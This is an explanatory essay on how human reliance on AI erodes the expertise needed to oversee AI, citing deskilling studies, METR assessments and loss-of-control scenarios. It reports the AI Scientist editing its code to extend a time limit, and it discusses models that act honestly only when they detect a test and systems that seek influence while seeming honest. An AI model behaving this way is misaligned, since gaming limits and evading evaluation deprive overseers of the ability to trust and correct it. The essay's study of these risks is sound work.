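# Epistemic degradation as a threat to humans' ability to oversee AI

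## What people must be able to do to oversee AI

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system, judge what it does, and correct or stop it when needed. Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's ability, alone or together, to find out what is true and to judge claims. It could weaken oversight because people who hand their work to AI systems may lose the knowledge they need to notice when those systems go wrong. Oversight procedures could then continue while catching fewer and fewer faults. The extreme outcome is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose behaviour they would reject.

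Some of the faults overseers look for are ordinary mistakes, such as a bug or a wrong dosage. Others come from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues or favours outcomes its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put this first among the 88 risks in its 2026 stock-market prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company told investors that its models had behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and might do so again. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording does not show how often this happens.

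*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of oversight, which requires deliberate activity and not just a person's presence. An organisation must assign people to the job and train them, and the oversight is effective only to the extent that harms become rarer or less severe. The least demanding task is to take over when the system fails. It is harder to catch the system's errors while it appears to be working. The hardest task is to overrule the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the person and system together do better than either would alone.

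Suppose a team at an AI company must decide whether to release a new model. The team has a long report, for which AI systems ran many of the tests, graded the transcripts and drafted the summary. The team must use it to make a safety assessment, an overall judgement, based on many pieces of evidence, of how likely a system is to cause serious harm. According to the summary, the model lied in 2 of 1,000 test conversations, where a lie is a false answer from a model that had the right one available. This example is invented but close to current practice. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic told investors it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits.

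### Four abilities

The team needs to understand the task, obtain evidence independent of the system, judge that evidence, and act on the judgement.

People have to understand how an AI should be tested before they can find faults in the testing. For a test of honesty, somebody on the team has to know which topics it should cover, what pressure it should put on the model, and what instructions the model should have beforehand. A reader without that knowledge would not notice a missing test, so a report with twelve sound tests would look complete even if there should have been a thirteenth.

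Evidence is independent, for practical purposes, if it would probably have been different had the report been wrong. Asking the AI grader to mark the same transcripts again doesn't provide independent evidence, because whatever made it miss a lie the first time still affects it. It is better for a person to read some of the transcripts. If 20 of the roughly 1,000 conversations the grader passed contain a lie it missed, a person who picks 100 of those conversations at random has about an 88% chance of selecting at least one of the 20.

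The overseer still has to recognise a lie when she reads it. If the lie concerns chemistry and she knows little chemistry, a fluent false answer will look like a true one. If she would recognise only one such lie in four, her chance of finding any at all drops from 88% to about 40%, even though she follows the same procedure and reads the same number of pages. Gaube and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the right cue has to be available and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly.

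Acting on the judgement takes authority, willingness and a workable option. The reviewer who finds a lie must be able to reach someone who can postpone the release, and that person must be willing to accept the consequences of the delay. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies tend to concentrate on this last stage, based on fieldwork with AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) in a computational biology laboratory. Companies give users pause buttons, approval prompts and undo options, but a user who cannot follow what an agent has been doing cannot know when to press pause.

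Epistemic degradation erodes the understanding, evidence and judgement that people need to oversee AI. It is easy to miss because it can leave their power to act intact, with the controls still working and the same people still authorised to use them. The loss can be described more precisely in terms of verification capacity, which is the ability to detect a specified kind of error without help from the AI system or checker in question. A reviewer may have plenty of this capacity for bugs in test code and almost none for lies about chemistry, so the claim that "people can still check the work" means little unless it specifies the kind of error.

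### Three kinds of overseer

Users oversee AI by checking its answers. For example, a radiologist looks at the scan behind an AI-generated report, and a programmer reads a suggested fix before accepting it. Users often know their own case better than anyone else does, which gives them independent evidence to check answers against. But they rarely see how the developer trained or tested the model, and their main power is to reject its output.

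The developer's staff, including the release team, decide how to train a model and whether to release it. Members of the release team can read the transcripts, rerun a test with their own code and hold back the launch, so they have the best evidence and the most power of anyone involved. They also have the most to read, usually with a launch date approaching.

Outsiders such as auditors, regulators (some with legal duties of oversight) and voters judge the developer's claims, mostly starting from what the developer lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found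 most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot retrace how METR reached that estimate, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's admission that they must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Auditors also depend on the company's goodwill for access, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as a matter of company policy.

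A user who trusts a newly released model is relying on the release team's reading of its report, and so is a regulator who sees only the published summary. If the team misses a fault, users and regulators have less evidence with which to catch it. Many thousands of users will try things the team never thought of and may find faults it missed, but only after the model has been released.

### When checking is easier than producing

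Overseers can sometimes check work with much less skill or effort than it took to do. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Mathematical proofs are somewhat similar, in that finding one may take years, but a reader only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones.

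Code with tests comes close to this. The programmer runs the program on inputs for which she knows the right output and compares the results. Passing shows only that the program is right on those inputs, so the check still depends on someone understanding the task well enough to write good tests.

The output may also not show how the system arrived at it. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers had set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. A reader who saw only the finished result would not know this. This is a serious problem for scientific work because people trust a result based on the method used to get it, and Passi and Singh point out that the steps an agent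 happened to take are not automatically a method.

Now return to the release report and suppose that nobody disputes the count of 2 lies in 1,000 conversations. Does it show that the model is honest? An honest model would produce a result like that. So would a model that gives honest answers when a conversation resembles a test and behaves differently elsewhere; call it a test-aware model. If these are the only two possibilities, probability theory gives the value of the evidence exactly:

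odds of honesty after the test = odds before the test × P(result if honest) / P(result if test-aware)

In a made-up example, if an honest model would get this result 99% of the time and a test-aware model 95% of the time, the result raises the odds that the model is honest by a factor of only 1.04, so the team has learned almost nothing. If a test-aware model would get it only 10% of the time, the factor is 9.9, which is strong evidence. The team cannot learn which factor applies by recounting the lies. Somebody has to judge how well the model can recognise a test, and that may take as much expertise as designing the experiment. Much of safety research consists of tasks like this, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable.

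Ease of checking also affects which skills AI systems acquire. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and works best where a computer can confirm success, as in coding and mathematics. METR's latest tests included tasks where a computer can't easily do so. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's own staff judged the results of one, but they suggest that in late 2026 people were still better at some of the judgement that a release decision requires.

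### How much work now passes through AI

The clearest figures are for code, and they come from the companies themselves. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus does not define "contribution", and Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports. Google's engineers approve that code, but their approval does not show how closely they read it.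 An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code as before cannot give each line the same attention.

For the length of task that models complete, the usual yardstick is METR's 50% time horizon: the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In its simplest form the curve is

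p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the chance is one half. METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed h doubling about every seven months; among more recent models the doubling time has been closer to four months.

The trend is more certain than any single value of h. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of h also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks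 and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks overstate what AI does in real work because they favour tasks that a computer can mark. It relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI can handle only much shorter tasks than the charts imply. OpenAI's own figures, which the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), are still impressive. By its count, agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours,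 up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Its researchers still consider themselves better than the agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one doubted this would last.

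At success rates like these, people have to tell the finished work from the failures, and they are running short of time to do it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its agents began working more hours than its human staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees, and these agents spent around 80% of each session waiting for a person to reply. Anthropic also warned investors that its measurements lag, so it might detect a sharp acceleration only after the fact. In the same filing, covered in Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company said it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

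## The argument that lost judgement leads to lost control

If companies cannot build new generations of AI safely without human understanding, as Anthropic told its investors, then a decline in that understanding is a safety problem. The argument for this starts with everyday reliance on AI and ends with loss of control:

1. People hand AI systems more and more of the work of finding things out and judging claims.
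2. As they do so, they become less able to judge that work for themselves.
3. Some AI systems have dangerous flaws.
4. People whose judgement is weaker notice fewer of these flaws.
5. Some of the flaws that nobody notices grow until nobody can correct them.

So growing reliance on AI raises the chance of loss of control.

The argument fails if any one premise is false, and the evidence for them is uneven. Growing reliance is documented, at least for code, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Experiments can test whether reliance weakens judgement, and some have already found that people lose skills. Researchers can also test whether weaker judges miss more by planting errors in AI work and counting how many each reviewer catches. The results may not carry over to future AI, because researchers cannot plant the flaws of a system that nobody has built yet. Current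 models sometimes behave in misaligned ways, but the premise that later ones will have flaws serious enough to threaten human control is a prediction. The last premise is also a prediction.

### Where the argument comes from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for her is much harder. That help succeeds only if his vote would bring about the kind of society he wants, and nobody can observe that when he votes. Trial and error is therefore little use, and the helper has to understand why the advice is good.

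Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion much faster than it improves this kind of help. He sees the same gap between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between making people feel less uncertain and giving them more knowledge.

The first half of his essay describes how this gap affects society. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on systems that optimize for measurable stand-ins for what people want, and the stand-ins gradually diverge from what people actually want. Investors, for example, end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect. For a while people notice such problems and fix them. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for humans to work out, and automated systems take over that job as well. People may never agree that things have gone wrong,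 partly because many of them really are getting richer.

The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, since good scores lead to wider use. Favouring systems that seem honest doesn't help, because seeming honest then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano argues that people can suppress such systems only if they have "some kind of epistemic advantage" over them, meaning that people are better at seeing through the systems' behaviour than the systems are at disguising it. Once AI systems can outthink people, the checks must be automated too, and the checking systems could also come to seek influence. Eventually society would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. He thinks this failure would probably come during a war, a natural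 disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are least able to respond.

Developers can have an epistemic advantage over a model without being more intelligent than it. They can run the same model thousands of times and read its logs, which the model can't do to them. How long this access will make up for weaker reasoning is one of the main points in dispute. Christiano also admits that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He sees some hope in the fact that training changes a system in small steps, so it may settle into roughly the intended behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. His essay describes a scenario and offers no measurements, but one part of the scenario has begun to happen, as AI companies now use AI systems to help audit AI systems.

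*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar outcome could arise without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human labour and thought. A government that relies on taxes has to keep its citizens productive, while one that relies on oil revenue depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar wherever AI comes to generate most of the wealth. People could lose their influence this way even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

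In this account, weaker judgement contributes to the loss of control in several ways. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. AI decisions might become too complex for people to review at all, or to review without the help of more AI. Firms and workers also have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace, so those skills could become scarce before AI replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a loss of influence would be hard to measure, because there is often no outside reference point for how well an economy or a culture serves people.

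But poor judgement does not drive the process. People who fully understood what was happening could still lose their influence if their government no longer needed their taxes or military service. A company that insisted on close human oversight could still lose business to one that did not. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore gives good reason to think that people could lose control slowly, but only partial support for the idea that this would happen because they failed to notice. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share a sometimes unstated assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have time to learn how to judge the systems they already had.

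The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a narrower view, discussing human autonomy as people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, one study cited in the report found that clinicians detected tumours less often after several months of AI-assisted colonoscopies.

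The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, together with effects on jobs, and loss of control as a malfunction. Its evidence on autonomy supports the premise that reliance weakens judgement, but doesn't bear on whether flaws become impossible to correct. Its finding that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use is more relevant to missed flaws, because dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

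### Catastrophe or risk multiplier

Epistemic degradation might be a catastrophe in its own right. Suppose every AI system does what its operators ask and everybody is well off, but people can no longer tell where their society is heading or whether they would approve. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it had chosen. The first half of Christiano's essay ends with a similar outcome.

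Critics could reply that people already live under institutions they barely understand, and that many would happily understand less in return for wealth and safety. The disagreement is partly about values, so evidence alone will not settle it. It also depends on whether the loss of understanding is permanent, since people can sometimes relearn what they have forgotten.

Alternatively, epistemic degradation might be a risk multiplier, which makes other dangers more likely to end in catastrophe without being a catastrophe itself. If a city's smoke alarms stop working, it has no more fires than before, but more of them become large. The second half of Christiano's essay fits this reading, because weak judgement causes harm there by failing to screen out influence-seeking systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual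 loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

The difference would matter in practice if developers eliminated misalignment in every AI system. If lost judgement only multiplies the danger from misalignment, people would then be safe from losing control this way, however bad their judgement became. If it is a catastrophe in its own right, they might still lose the ability to steer their society.

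### A simple model of the multiplier

The multiplier reading amounts to a product of three chances:

risk = P(dangerous flaw) × P(people miss it, if it exists) × P(no recovery, if they miss it)

Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw, reviewers miss such flaws 20% of the time, and society fails to recover from half of the flaws they miss. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%. If the reviewers' judgement deteriorates until they miss 60% of dangerous flaws, the risk triples to 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%, even though the AI has not changed.

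The difference adds up over many systems. If a company released 20 of them and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% at the lower rate and 46% at the higher one. But the risks would not be independent, since the same reviewers, with the same blind spots, would probably check all 20.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the formula does show how much the risk depends on the chance of a dangerous flaw. If that chance is zero, the risk is zero whatever the reviewers miss. If it is 0.1%, tripling the miss rate raises the risk only from 0.01% to 0.03%. Someone who thinks dangerous misalignment is very unlikely can therefore accept all the evidence about declining judgement and still not worry much about loss of control.

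The formula stays correct when the factors are related, because each chance after the first is conditional on what came before it. But changing one factor may change the others. For example, developers train models partly on human ratings. If the raters overlook a flaw, they may reward it, which makes the next model more likely to have it. People will also find it harder to repair a system they do not understand. On the other hand, AI may become safer over the same years that people come to rely on it more.

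| What changes | Flaw | Missed | No recovery | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| Judgement worsens | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| Judgement worsens and repair gets harder | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Judgement worsens, repair gets harder and flaws become more common | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 7.2% |
| Judgement worsens but AI becomes safer | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
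| Judgement worsens but AI has no dangerous flaws | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0% |

When AI becomes safer in this table, the risk falls below its starting point even though reviewers miss three times as large a share of the dangerous flaws. Declining judgement would therefore be tolerable if AI systems became safer faster than people became worse at checking them. But somebody has to establish that the systems are safer, and that requires the judgement that is declining.

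The miss rate also depends on the kind of flaw, so an estimate based on ordinary bugs would understate the risk if the real danger were a model that can detect when it is being tested.

The miss rate doesn't have to rise smoothly, either. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, argue that oversight often collapses at a threshold. In normal conditions, AI help makes up for what people no longer understand, so their work looks as good as ever. The loss becomes visible when something unusual happens and they have to work out which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues think people can avoid this without keeping every manual skill. A programmer can forget a language's syntax, for instance, provided she can still reason about how the program might fail and what must always be true of it.

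Lin and colleagues' position paper does not establish where the threshold lies or that the drop is sudden. If they are right, though, several years of good results would be weak evidence that an organisation could cope with an emergency. More reliable AI could even make the problem worse, because people would have fewer failures to learn from.

### How experts rank overreliance

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

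Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list.

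Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but eighth as a top concern. The experts still gave it, like every other risk on the list, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to prevent it.

This pattern could arise if overreliance is a risk multiplier, meaning that it does harm mainly by letting other failures through. An expert might then count the resulting deaths under misalignment or cyberattacks and still name overreliance as a concern. One participant wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". But Saeri and colleagues suggest other explanations. All participants chose top concerns, but only those with relevant expertise rated severity, and 111 claimed expertise in overreliance. A risk may seem more striking to people outside its field. The severity scale may also have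 left out some of what worried people. Because the study asked about each risk separately, its results cannot show whether one risk makes another worse.

The category is also an imperfect match for epistemic degradation. It includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the misuse of AI in medical emergencies, while people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" falls under a separate category, loss of human agency and autonomy. Five years is a short time for a slow decline to do catastrophic damage. The panel may have been unusually worried, since some members had put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking is a useful record of what specialists feared in late 2025, but it is weak evidence on whether lost judgement leads to lost control.

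### Absolute and relative decline

In an absolute decline, people get worse at judging, so they catch fewer errors in a piece of work than they would once have caught in the same piece. In a relative decline, people stay as good as they were while the work gets harder to judge. Either can produce the same rise in missed flaws. A simple way to see this is to let the miss rate depend on the gap between a reviewer's skill, s, and the difficulty of the work, d:

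P(miss) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − d))

The reviewer misses 20% of flaws when her skill exceeds the difficulty by 1.39 units, and 60% when it falls short by 0.41 units. This 1.8-unit change has the same effect whether her skill fell or the difficulty rose.

Christiano mostly has relative decline in mind, since he expects human reasoning to become weaker compared with new forms of reasoning. The evidence on critical thinking in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concerns absolute decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe some of each, with less investment in human skills while AI decisions become more complex. (What they call "relative disempowerment" is a different thing, in which people keep their wealth but have a shrinking share of economic influence.)

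Practice is the obvious remedy for absolute decline. Reviewers can do part of their work without AI, and employers can keep training beginners in tasks that AI could do more cheaply. Practice would not be enough against relative decline, because a reviewer who keeps all her current skills may still be unable to judge the research of a much more capable model. Developers would have to make the work easier to check, give reviewers better tools for judging it, or avoid relying on work that nobody can check. Many of the better tools would themselves be AI systems, so Christiano's worry about automated checks would apply to them too.

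An organisation could find out which decline it faces by testing its reviewers every year, without AI help, on the same set of old tasks with planted errors. If they catch fewer errors each time, their skill is falling. If their scores hold steady but they miss more of the errors planted in current AI work, that work is becoming too hard for them to check. The organisation would need to track individual scores as well as the team's, because the team's score can also fall when experienced reviewers leave and their replacements have never learned to do the work unaided.

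## How reliance on AI erodes expertise or prevents it from forming

Automation usually takes over routine work and leaves people to deal with the cases it cannot handle. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that doing the routine work is also what keeps people able to deal with the abnormal cases. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) applies her argument to people who check work with the help of AI. Suppose a company uses an AI system to look for faults in changes to its software, and plans for experienced staff to take over if the system breaks down. Those staff may have done very little checking on their own since the system was introduced, especially if it has worked well.

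### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a programmer might read every change to her company's software, guess what could go wrong, and later find out whether she was right. Once an AI checker starts flagging faults, she reads mainly the lines it flags, so she makes fewer guesses and gets fewer corrections. She becomes slower to notice warning signs she used to spot at once, and eventually she misses some of them. She may not realize this, because her results are as good as ever while the checker is running.

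A beginner has no such skill to lose, but relying on AI can keep him from developing it. Without AI, he tries something, gets stuck, forms a theory about the cause and tests it. If an AI system gives him the answer as soon as he gets stuck, he finishes the task but doesn't find out which of his assumptions was wrong. When he later has to check AI-written code for the same mistake, he has no experience of working through it himself. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, calls this "upskilling inhibition" and treats it as a separate problem from deskilling. Their systematic review found little measurement of either problem. Of its 22 papers, six reported interviews and the other 16 were reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

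Gan and Gan describe a person's future skill as whatever survives of her present skill plus whatever new practice adds. In its simplest form:

skill next year = (1 − d) × skill this year + p

where d is the share of skill that fades each year and p is what a year's practice adds. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that 10% fades each year and normal practice adds 0.1. An expert with a skill of 1 then stays at 1. If AI takes over most of the work and practice adds only 0.02 a year, she falls to about 0.48 after ten years. A beginner who starts from zero would reach 0.65 in ten years of normal practice, but only 0.13 with the reduced amount.

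Both are heading for the same low level of 0.2, but the expert takes much longer to get there. An organisation with plenty of experienced staff could therefore seem fine for years while its newer staff learned very little. The formula leaves out at least one important fact, that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

### Airline pilots

Airlines had this problem long before AI, because autopilots and flight computers do much of the flying. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014) of airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots had retained their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flight, such as tracking the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. Arthur and colleagues (1998) had similarly found that unused skills fade faster when they depend on thinking or accuracy than when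 they are physical. This is a concern for human oversight of AI, which depends almost entirely on thinking.

Long experience doesn't seem to make up for a lack of recent practice. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) that tested how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots could land by hand using instruments. Recent flying predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did. This is a correlation, and pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways. But in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, worried by a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

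### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Colonoscopy, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, provides more direct evidence about AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Hospitals use this rate to measure quality because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works.

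Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

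It is less clear that these doctors had lost a skill. They were still practising without AI in almost half of their examinations (648 of 1,382), and three months is a short time to forget a skill after 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off. If so, the problem was reduced effort more than lost knowledge, which would still be bad for their patients but might be easier to reverse.

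The patients may also have been different. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This gave the centres room to take more people from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many of the examinations in the study after the AI arrived as before. One of the paper's less prominent results fits this explanation. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is no better than they had managed without it a few months earlier. In another trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients had been similar, and the doctors had slackened only when the AI was off, one would expect the assisted rate to be well above 28.4%. (It is also possible that the doctors had become worse at searching whether the AI was on or off.)

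There are other reasons for caution. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12 points, but some of that drop may be chance, since unusually good months are often followed by ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

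A later trial in Norway found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is rougher than the adenoma detection rate because it relies on the doctor's own estimate of the polyp's size.

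| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but there was no clear sign that they had learned to find more without it.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear over time once people stop using AI. The Polish case is more relevant to AI oversight, because people who review AI work will probably keep using AI for most of it.

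The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 more months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Some of them did very few examinations in that phase, and one did only 14.

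The other evidence from colonoscopy is mostly reassuring, though thin. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later on, but the study included only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the wider research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to think that doctors who are used to AI pay less attention without it, but little evidence that they forget how to do the job.

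### Learning to program with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI stops people from acquiring a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. A random half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

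The quiz tested whether people understood the main concepts, could read code and could find bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, partly because syntax errors are easy to fix with AI or a web search. They were mainly interested in the skills people need to supervise AI-written code.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was widest for questions about finding bugs. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

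Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors come from misunderstanding how Trio works, so a programmer who fixes one without AI has to learn something the quiz tests. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

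| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

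The people who relied on AI to check their work took the longest and learned the least. Those who used it to understand the code did far better, even when it had written the code for them. But Shen and Tamkin randomized only who got the AI and let people choose how to use it, so perhaps stronger or more curious programmers ask more about concepts and would have done well anyway. The groups are also very small, and the best average score comes from a group of two.

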